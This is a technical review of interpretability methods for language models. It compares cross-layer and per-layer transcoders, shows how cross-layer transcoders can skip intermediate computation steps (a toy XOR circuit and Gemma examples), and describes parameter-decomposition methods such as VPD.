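The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was slightly more accurate than the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) when little of the model was replaced, but slightly less accurate under full replacement. PLTs were also more accurate under full replacement on the two other datasets. This may be because a CLT latent that is wrongly active in an early layer writes its error to every later layer as well. However, the differences are small, and accuracy is a coarse measure.

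### Testing the connections by changing the original model

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions about the original model by changing the model's activations. Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph predicts along all paths between the two latents. The rank correlation was 0.72, so latents with more predicted influence usually had larger effects. This measure doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

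Removing a CLT latent from the original model is complicated because the latent writes to several layers. If the second and third layers in the three-layer example amplify what the first layer writes, subtracting $u/3$ from the first layer's output already makes the later layers write less. Also subtracting the latent's other two decoder vectors would remove the same contributions twice.

To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. In the correlation test, the range was the latent's own layer and the next two. Only the original MLP layers after that range can respond to the change.

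Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure nearly guarantees that the direct connections in the graph will pass the test. The test mainly gives information about indirect effects, where one latent changes a second, which then changes a third. It also can't distinguish joint computation from amplification within the range, because the researchers set the outputs of the layers that would respond differently in the two cases.

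A broader test makes the same change to the residual stream at one token position in both the original model and the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly before the change. Both models keep their attention patterns fixed. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The difference in direction alone would give an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, even if the predicted change had the best possible length, so it accounts for most of this error.

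Over later layers, the directions of the changes became less similar only gradually, but their sizes became very inaccurate, especially for larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps the normalization factors fixed. In the original model, normalization limits the effect of a growing change.

PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The squared error of PLTs was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over the following layers. So CLTs don't show the same large advantage on this test of whether the replacement responds like the original as they do in replacement score.

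Experiments on single prompts often look more successful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Reversing the latents for the 9 gave 91, however, rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

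Such experiments usually change a group of latents at once, in the range of layers where the effect is largest. Setting latents to zero often doesn't change the output, so the researchers use negative multiples of the original activations. These experiments can confirm that a group of latents matters in roughly the expected way, but the graphs make much more precise predictions about individual latents and layers.

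### Dividing the active latents among the layers

With JumpReLU, training determines how many latents are active in each layer, but researchers can't set the total exactly. Applying TopK in each layer fixes the total but gives every layer the same number of active latents, even though some layers are harder to imitate. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead rank the latents of all layers together and keep those with the highest scores. A latent's score is its activation multiplied by the joint length of its decoder vectors.

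For example, suppose the latents in one layer score 9, 7 and 6, those in another score 3, 1 and 0.5, and only four may be active. Choosing two per layer keeps 9, 7, 3 and 1, while ranking all six together keeps 9, 7, 6 and 3.

They trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers, using 32,768 latents per layer. The batch method in the table ranks latents over all layers and all tokens in a training batch. The replacement and completeness scores are averages over 100 prompts:

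| Method of choosing latents | L0 | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK over a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

All four are CLTs, so the comparison doesn't test PLTs. The comparison with TopK in each layer is the most controlled because both methods use the same number of active latents and the same training settings. JumpReLU may have done worse partly because of a training problem, since 41 percent of its latents had stopped activating, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK methods. The batch method reached an FVU of 27.0 percent in training. Outside training it needs a fixed threshold for each latent, and these thresholds were too high.

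JumpReLU had the highest FVU but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high replacement score to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths from the input to the output. Researchers should therefore be cautious when comparing replacement scores at different values of L0.

The middle layers were the hardest to imitate. With 10 active latents in every layer, FVU was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers and over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. CLIP shows the same pattern, but milder. This contradicts Barez and colleagues, who say that middle layers often have the best reconstruction. Cross-Layer TopK used 12 to 14 latents in most layers from 10 to 22, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. It lowered the error in the first 27 layers and raised it in the last nine.

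FVU fell by about 11 percent of its value with each doubling of the dictionary size and by about 9 percent with each doubling of the number of active latents. If the dictionary-size trend continued, halving FVU would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. That trend was measured only for dictionaries of 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer.

### Training cost

The number of decoder matrices makes CLTs expensive. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions and each layer has $m$ latents, a CLT has

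$$\frac{md}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

parameters, ignoring biases. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, describe open-source software for training CLTs and apply it to Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. Their CLT has 65,536 latents per layer. By this formula it has about 20 billion parameters, many times as many as the model it imitates.

Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 GPU-hours to train a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 to train one with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B. Both estimates are for more than 300 million training tokens.

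Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer. For Llama, the stored activations took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing each number with less precision and compressing the result, though the lower precision added a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent.

Most latents are inactive on any one token, so software can save computation by reading only the decoder vectors of the active ones. Zhuo and colleagues did this and also divided the decoder differently among their 128 GPUs, which together cut the time for a training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. Reading only the active vectors was simpler because the number of active latents was fixed. With JumpReLU the number varies, so CLT-Forge starts with the ordinary calculation and switches to the sparse one once few enough latents are active.

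Draye and colleagues report that their cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama have an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 and replacement scores of about 0.8. They train the transcoders to minimize reconstruction error because training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results.

### Latents that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT latents write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly to every layer up to the last, and most are in between. Cross-layer superposition could explain this pattern, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The pattern would be strong evidence that many features are in cross-layer superposition if each decoder vector showed how much its layer contributes to computing the feature.

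The residual stream grows with depth, including in the 18-layer model. Because of normalization, a feature must double in strength to remain equally visible when the stream doubles in size, so later layers have to keep adding to it. A CLT can represent all of these additions with one latent, even if the first layer computed the feature alone.

The penalty also encourages latents to write to many layers, since each additional layer adds almost nothing to the penalty of a strongly active latent. Wide decoders were already misleading in the standard crosscoders that *fmxcoders* examined. A CLT latent always takes its activation from one layer, regardless of how the original network computes the feature.

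For CLIP, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* measures how much each layer's latents contribute to the CLT's prediction of a later layer's MLP output. For image patches, most of the prediction comes from that layer's own latents. For the summary token, it comes from latents throughout the network, and several early layers contribute at least as much as the last one.

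Removing the largest contribution to the last MLP output lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the four largest contributions gave 80.6 percent. These experiments change only the prediction of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), so they identify the latents that the prediction depends on. But early latents could predict the last layer's output well even if the original model computes that output entirely in the last layer.

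A more direct test would subtract only a latent's first decoder vector from the original model and let the later MLP layers respond. In the three-layer example, the second and third layers should still write $u/3$ each under joint computation, but less under amplification. The broader perturbation test also lets the original layers respond, but Ameisen and colleagues report averages over many changes, which don't show how many latents behave in each way.

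## When cross-layer transcoders skip steps the network takes

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge the work of several layers into one latent. This is useful when the layers build a single feature together. But a CLT can also merge the steps of a circuit in which one layer writes an intermediate result and a later layer turns it into something new. The CLT's graph then connects the input directly to the final feature and leaves out the intermediate one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this in a network small enough to check by hand and looks for signs of it in language models.

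### A circuit with two steps

The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. Lange and colleagues set the weights themselves. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

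If a is true and b is false, then $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$. If b is true and a is false, $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both neurons are 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 when "a XOR b" is true and 0 otherwise, and $g + h$ does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which gives the result:

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Active in the first layer | $r$ |
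|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | two neurons | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | one neuron | 0 |
| Neither true | 4 | none | 0 |

All nine values (four inputs, four intermediate values and the result) have their own directions in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 latents per layer. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, none of its second-layer latents was active, and the reconstruction relied entirely on eight first-layer latents. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they write the correct values to both layers. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that would otherwise be wrong.

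This CLT computes the result directly from the first layer's input, while the network computes it in the second layer from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Without those four values, that layer's neuron would compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ on every input.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they kept the two steps. The second layer's transcoder read only the four intermediate values and was active only on the four inputs that make the expression true. Its design didn't guarantee this, because the original inputs are still in the residual stream at the second layer and its latents could have read a, b, c and d instead. But a PLT can't leave out the second layer entirely, because it needs an active latent there whenever that layer writes something.

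### Why the shortcut has a lower penalty

Counting active latents in the toy network shows what the CLT gains. A single latent can detect any one of the 16 inputs. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 if a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. A dictionary of such latents works as a lookup table. Three replacements that all match the network exactly compare as follows:

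| Replacement | Latents | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network's five neurons | 5 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table for the first layer, copy of the second layer's neuron | 13 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table in the first layer that writes to both layers | 12 | 0.75 |

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need an average of at least 1.00 active latents per input, because the first layer's output is nonzero on 12 of the 16 inputs and the second layer's on 4. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reach 0.75 by leaving out the second layer's latents. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained had about two active latents per input. They had standardized the outputs, which changes these counts because zero then stands for the average output.

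Lange and colleagues expect the same incentive in larger models. A wide network with one hidden layer can approximate a deep one, and a CLT's first-layer latents form such a network because they can write to every later layer. Approximating a deep computation this way usually takes many more units, which should favor the real intermediate steps. But some first-layer latents must be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output, and giving an active latent more decoder vectors adds little to the penalty.

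Because the penalty uses the joint length of a latent's decoder vectors, writing a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers counts as

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

Writing to nine layers therefore counts as 3. Nine separate latents, each writing to one layer, would count as 9 in total.

The tanh in the standard penalty can add to this advantage. Suppose every latent has the same activation $z$, and $c$ is the constant inside the tanh. The penalties for writing to nine layers are then:

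| | $cz = 0.1$ | $cz = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nine latents, one layer each | 0.90 | 8.99 |
| One latent, joint length 3 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| One latent, summed length 9 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The square root accounts for most of the advantage when latents are weakly active. When a latent is strongly active, the tanh gives it a penalty of about 1 regardless of how the lengths are combined. TopK dictionaries don't penalize length, so additional decoder vectors incur no penalty. The method of Zhuo and colleagues may favor additional vectors, because it ranks latents by activation times joint length. At equal activation, a latent that writes to nine layers scores three times as high as one that writes to a single layer.

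The penalty doesn't depend on whether a latent is a legitimate merger or a shortcut. A latent that writes the same feature to nine layers has the same joint length as one that replaces a chain of nine different steps, if the vectors they write are equally long.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs in language models take shortcuts, their early layers should have more active latents than their later ones. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active in each. They trained the PLTs together on one summed loss, as they did the CLT, to keep the two setups as similar as possible.

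In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the last layers had very few, while in the PLTs the number was similar in every layer. The difference therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders and not from the activations. But a CLT that correctly merged jointly computed or amplified features would also need fewer latents in later layers, so the result doesn't show that the CLT skips steps.

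Other CLTs distribute their active latents differently across layers. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organizations reports that the number of active latents generally rose through the model and dropped sharply in the last few layers. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B, the middle layers used the most latents. Both results come from CLTs that choose latents by rank instead of with JumpReLU. They show that not all CLTs use the first layer heavily, although a CLT could still skip steps that begin in the middle of a model.

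Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using publicly available transcoders. They ran 60 prompts, a third of which were memorized text such as software licenses. For each layer, they measured how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from latents up to that layer. This share grew roughly linearly with depth for the per-layer transcoders, while for the cross-layer transcoder nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

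Part of this contrast follows from how the graphs assign credit. If a latent reads the first layer and writes mainly to the twentieth, the graph assigns its whole contribution to the first. The two dictionaries also came from different groups that used different training methods. Still, with contributions this concentrated, a researcher tracing a prediction through this CLT will see very few intermediate steps, however many the model takes.

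### Two accounts of a software license

The MIT License, a standard text attached to many programs, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorized it and predicts "sell" after "and/or" with almost 100 percent probability. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got different explanations.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce the word "sell". One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". It receives input from latents for the "and/or" construction and for software licenses, and directly from words specific to this license. The other group is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "install". The model seems to use general grammar and add a correction for the memorized word.

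The CLT graph also contains a latent that promotes "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active on nearly all text. According to this graph, the model looks up the answer from the words of the license and makes little use of general grammar. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group.

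They then tested whether that group matters outside the license. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active in the expected places on 11 of the 20 prompts with verb lists and on none of the others. When they steered the original model against these latents, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On a license they had invented, the same steering shifted the prediction toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

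This is the best evidence from a real model that a CLT left out something the network uses. When researchers changed the direction, the original model responded as expected from the PLT latents, on text it can't have memorized. A latent that merely stood for "we are in the MIT License" couldn't account for this. But the experiment shows only that changing the direction affects the verb form, not how the model computes it, and the latents were inactive on nearly half of the lists where they should have been active.

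The case also doesn't show why the CLT lacks such a latent. One commenter on the work suggested that this CLT may have just missed one feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the training objective encourages such omissions, and that the group was working on more cases. Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest to represent with a lookup table, so the CLT may have failed on the license for an additional reason. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead use a lookup table, and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLTs.

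### From Copenhagen to Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues had found a similar discrepancy when they introduced CLTs. They gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph has a seven-step path made up only of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT replaces them all with latents in layer 1.

If the model was only keeping the Copenhagen feature strong enough for later layers to use, merging the chain makes the graph easier to read and loses little. Merging also makes tracing more reliable. If each of seven PLTs had a 90 percent chance of containing the right latent, the complete chain would appear in only 48 percent of cases. In the rest, a researcher tracing backward would get stuck at a missing latent.

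But the PLT graph also shows some Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and then latents for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. They don't report an experiment that settles whether it does.

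The example mixes two cases that researchers would want to treat differently. Strengthening "Copenhagen" is amplification, but going from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" is a separate step that requires knowledge about the world. A CLT can absorb both into the same early latent.

### Wide decoders and single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who had found that many PLT latents copy single neurons, did a preliminary check of two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they calculated the share of its squared decoder length that goes to layers after the one it reads. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer and to each of three later layers, this share is 3/4. They compared this share with how closely the latent's encoder matched a neuron in the layer it reads.

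The larger the share of a latent's writing that went to later layers, the less the latent resembled a neuron. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across the four layers tested in each model. Latents that didn't match a neuron usually had a share above 0.8. Late layers also had a distinct group of latents that matched neurons and had a share of about 0.5. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this suggests that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation.

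However, a CLT that worked perfectly could produce the same correlation. If neurons in ten layers jointly compute a feature and each layer writes an equal part, the latent for that feature has a share of 0.9 and shouldn't match any single neuron. The result still shows that most of what these CLTs write across layers comes from latents for which a neuron match can't serve as evidence.

### New inputs or the same steps

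Researchers disagree about whether a skipped step matters if the outputs are right. In the discussion of the toy model, one commenter argued that an unfaithful replacement is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. They suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than 1 and −1. Another commenter thought a one-layer CLT might count as faithful in this task, since one MLP layer could compute the whole function.

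Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on new inputs but thought faithfulness required more than that. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their outputs would never reveal that they work differently. For the same reason, Lange denied that a one-layer CLT could be faithful to a two-step circuit, even if it always gave the right output.

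The toy network illustrates both positions. The activations of four latents of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each input that makes the expression true, add up to the network's result on all 16 inputs. The sum also equals the network's result for every combination of values between −1 and 1, so tests on new inputs in that range would find no difference. Outside that range, the sum and the network's result can disagree. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the network gives $e = 2$ and $r = 1$, while all four latents are 0.

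An intervention can reveal the difference without unusual inputs. If a researcher sets $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second layer runs, the network's result is 0, but the four latents still predict 1 whenever the expression is true. So whether the missing step matters depends partly on how researchers use the graph. They may not need the step if they only want to predict outputs on ordinary text, but they do need it to change a particular intermediate result or to check that a model computes one at all.

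Lange and colleagues also point out that a lookup table may be possible only because the toy network is so small. A network that computes 20 XORs joined by AND, for example, needs 41 neurons, but a table with one latent for each input that makes the expression true needs $2^{20}$ latents, or about a million. CLTs for large models can't contain a table for every such computation. They can still have latents for the combinations that occur most often in the training text, and would then skip steps on common inputs and give larger errors on rare ones.

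### Cutting the connection between layers

Researchers can test directly whether a later layer depends on an earlier one by removing only the interaction between them, as Lange and colleagues propose. The earlier layer's output is still added to the final residual stream, but the later layer doesn't receive it. Removing a neuron or a whole layer can't show whether the layers work in parallel or in sequence, because it hurts the result in both cases.

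In the earlier formula for two consecutive MLP layers, the second layer's contribution changes from $M_2(x + M_1(x))$ to $M_2(x)$.

For a feature that normally ends at strength 1, the outcome depends on how the two layers produce it:

| Case | Normal contributions of the two layers | Final strength after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 |
| Amplification | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
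| Multi-step circuit | 0 + 1 | 0 |

The toy network fails this test as a multi-step circuit should. With the connection cut, its second neuron never becomes active.

In a language model, cutting off a layer's whole output would disturb many unrelated computations. A researcher would therefore remove only the part that belongs to the feature under study, such as what a CLT latent writes to the first layer. This requires the latent to describe the intermediate result accurately. If other latents also write part of that result, enough may remain for the second layer to work normally, and a multi-step circuit would look like joint computation. Attention adds another difficulty because the first layer can affect the second through other token positions.

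Bercovich and colleagues ran a coarse version of this experiment when they merged MLP layers of a Llama model with little loss of performance. But merging could break many circuits that a test doesn't use while barely lowering the test score, so the experiment has to be done feature by feature. Lange and colleagues report doing this only for their toy network.

They also suggest the simpler check of comparing the directions in which the two layers write. If the first layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later feature, they take this as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. That seems too strong, because MLP layers may often just copy a feature into a new direction, as the single-layer crosscoder results suggested. A change of direction is therefore a reason to run the test but can't replace it.

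### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to change the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of using their joint length. Writing to nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3. They hadn't tried this, but Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, had experimented with it a little and saw hardly any change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

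The tanh probably explains why so little changed, since a strongly active latent that writes to nine layers has a penalty of about 1 with either length, as calculated above. The change could matter more if the penalty kept growing with length. Even then, one latent that writes to nine layers would have the same penalty as nine separate latents, so training would favor neither the shortcut nor the real steps. As with crosscoders, a summed penalty would also tend to remove features that many layers each write weakly. Hansen's observation covers only the number of active latents per layer, which doesn't show whether the latents became more faithful.

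Another proposal is to penalize an uneven distribution of active latents across layers. Applying TopK in each layer already enforces an even distribution, and in the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues it did slightly worse than ranking the latents of all layers together. Lange and colleagues warn that evening out the distribution could force latents into layers that do little. It also might not restore the missing steps. In the toy network, a second-layer latent could meet the requirement by reading a, b, c and d while still ignoring the intermediate values.

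Researchers could also reward latents whose activations track those of real neurons in each layer. This would work well in the toy network, where every intermediate value has its own neuron, but less well for features in superposition, because no single neuron tracks them.

The remaining proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. This limits how many steps a latent can skip, and training takes much less compute. For a network with 80 layers, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, but one whose latents can write to only five layers needs about 400. If networks mostly divide features among neighboring layers, such a CLT could still recover many of them. It could also still skip steps between nearby layers, since the toy circuit fits inside a window of two layers. The crosscoder experiments found no natural width for the window. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath list as an open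 question whether researchers can restrict CLTs in this way without losing performance.

Their review also describes a less resource-intensive design, the incremental CLT, in which a latent has an encoder in every layer and its activation can grow as later layers add evidence. On GPT-2, it matched PLTs of the same size, and with a skip connection it matched CLTs. This design could describe gradual computation more accurately than a latent whose activation depends on one layer, but the review reports only its replacement score and error. These can't show whether it keeps the intermediate steps, because shortcuts also tend to raise the replacement score.

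For now, the most practical safeguard is to trace the same prompt with both a CLT and PLTs. PLTs had somewhat lower replacement scores in the review's tests. If an intermediate latent appears only in the PLT graph, a researcher knows which connection to cut in the original model.

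## Decomposing the weights instead of imitating the layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip a step in the original model's computation because it has its own weights, which only have to reproduce the outputs of the original layers. Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and splits the trained weights into parts that add up to those weights. If each input needs only a few parts, researchers can study the parts one at a time, much as they study latents. A part can include weights from several layers, so it could in principle contain a whole feature in cross-layer superposition.

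Bushnaq and colleagues applied this idea to a small language model in May 2026. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### Parts that add up to the original weights

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the matrix's input with $v_c$, multiplies $u_c$ by the result, and adds this to the output. Like a transcoder latent, it has one direction for reading and one for writing. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

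VPD splits each of an MLP layer's two matrices into subcomponents and keeps the original neurons between the two matrices. Unlike a latent, a subcomponent has no nonlinearity of its own, so any selection of subcomponents is a possible set of weights for the original network.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition makes necessary. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the matrix that stores them has the directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ as its columns. It equals

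$$w_1 e_1^\top + w_2 e_2^\top + w_3 e_3^\top,$$

where $e_i$ is the input with only feature $i$ present. When only the first feature is present, the second and third terms contribute nothing, so a researcher can remove them. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition would split this matrix into at most two parts, because its outputs have only two dimensions.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) recovered such parts from trained networks that stored 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10. The parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but were 6 to 11 percent too short.

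### Which parts an input needs

To find out which subcomponents matter on a given input, VPD trains a second network alongside them. This network reads the model's activations and predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 may stay, disappear or shrink by any amount. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence, for every combination of values $r_c$.

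This is much stricter than asking for the same predictions when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. For example, if one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

The stricter condition also prevents a decomposition from memorizing inputs. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input, and the data contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One subcomponent per coordinate is enough, but the third input needs both. A third subcomponent that reads and writes along (0.71, 0.71) could handle that input alone, like the memorizing latent in Olah's toy model. The first two would then count as unimportant on this input, so leaving them in should not change the output. But with all three present the output is (1.42, 1.42), twice what it should be. The remainder $\Delta$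 could cancel the excess, but it always counts as unimportant, so training also requires the correct output without it.

Nobody can test every combination, so training samples some values of $r_c$ at random and finds others through an adversarial search, which adjusts $r_c$ step by step to make the predictions as different from the original as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removals alone, a search could find removals of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random.

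Two penalties keep the explanation short. The first penalizes total importance, which favors using few subcomponents per token. The second discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important on $n$ tokens of a batch, the second penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. This quantity is about 4,480 for one subcomponent that is fully important on 500 tokens, but totals about 3,990 for two that are each fully important on 250, so training favors splitting the jobs between two subcomponents.

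### A computation spread over two layers

VPD has two predecessors. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each part is a full set of weights for the network. A part can therefore span layers directly, but 100 parts take 100 times as much memory as the network. Researchers must also choose in advance how many parts an input may use on average.

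Braun and colleagues tested APD on a network designed to spread its computations over two layers. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each. A fixed random matrix writes the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The residual stream carries each $x_i$ to the output, which leaves the 100 ReLU functions to two MLP layers with 25 neurons each.

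For each neuron and each input, they multiplied how strongly the neuron reads $x_i$ by how strongly it writes to $y_i$. The trained network used neurons in both layers to compute a single input's function. APD found parts that each corresponded closely to one input's function and used neurons similar to the trained network's in both layers. The match was less clean than in a version of the network with all 50 neurons in one layer.

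No single latent in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) could match such a part. The experiment shows that a decomposition can recover a computation spread over two layers without prior information about how the computation is divided between them. It is weaker evidence about superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the apparent sharing of neurons in the one-layer version of the network to a flaw in the training target, and the two-layer version may have the same flaw.

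The second predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), replaced APD's full-sized parts with the simpler subcomponents and tested their importance with random removals. SPD recovered the known computations in the same two-layer network and in a deeper one that was too difficult for APD. VPD adds the adversarial removals and the penalty on frequent use.

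The simpler subcomponents save memory, but each belongs to a single matrix. In the two-layer network, the computation for one input needs at least four subcomponents, two in each layer, with one to read the input and one to write the result. Researchers have to group these four to recover the whole mechanism. In the SPD experiments, they knew the right groups in advance.

### Grouping subcomponents across layers

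For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that are often important at the same token. They look for the grouping with the shortest total description:

$$\sum_i s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, n_i\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens that need group $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of subcomponents in that group. The first term is the number of bits needed to name a group, and the second is the length of the description of its weights. Merging two subcomponents saves a name whenever a token needs both, but adds unneeded weights to the description whenever a token needs only one.

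Suppose two subcomponents are needed equally often, and a token that needs one also needs the other with probability $p$. When there are many groups, merging shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 10$, $p$ has to be above about 60 percent.

A group that spans two layers may be two steps of a multi-step circuit rather than a feature in cross-layer superposition, because the steps of a circuit are also needed on the same tokens. Even then, the group contains each layer's own weights, so running it carries out both steps. In the XOR network of the previous section, a CLT could write the final result from the first layer, but VPD's first-layer subcomponents have to add up to weights that write nothing in the direction of that result. A subcomponent that wrote the result early would need others to cancel it, and the adversarial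 search could remove those.

### A language model with four layers

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a 67-million-parameter language model they had trained themselves. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. Each token needed 205 subcomponents on average.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents present and the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss:

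| Subcomponents present | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together are nearly equivalent to the model, but the roughly 200 chosen for each token perform only as well as the model did early in its training.

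One example shows how much the choice of test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when all others are removed. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 90 percent. Four of them carry information about "princess" forward, and two respond to the verb "lost". But when an adversarial search chose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.05 percent. A set chosen to withstand such searches had 150 subcomponents, and the search still lowered the probability to 44 percent. The six subcomponents therefore leave out most of what the model uses to make the prediction, even though they can produce it on their own.

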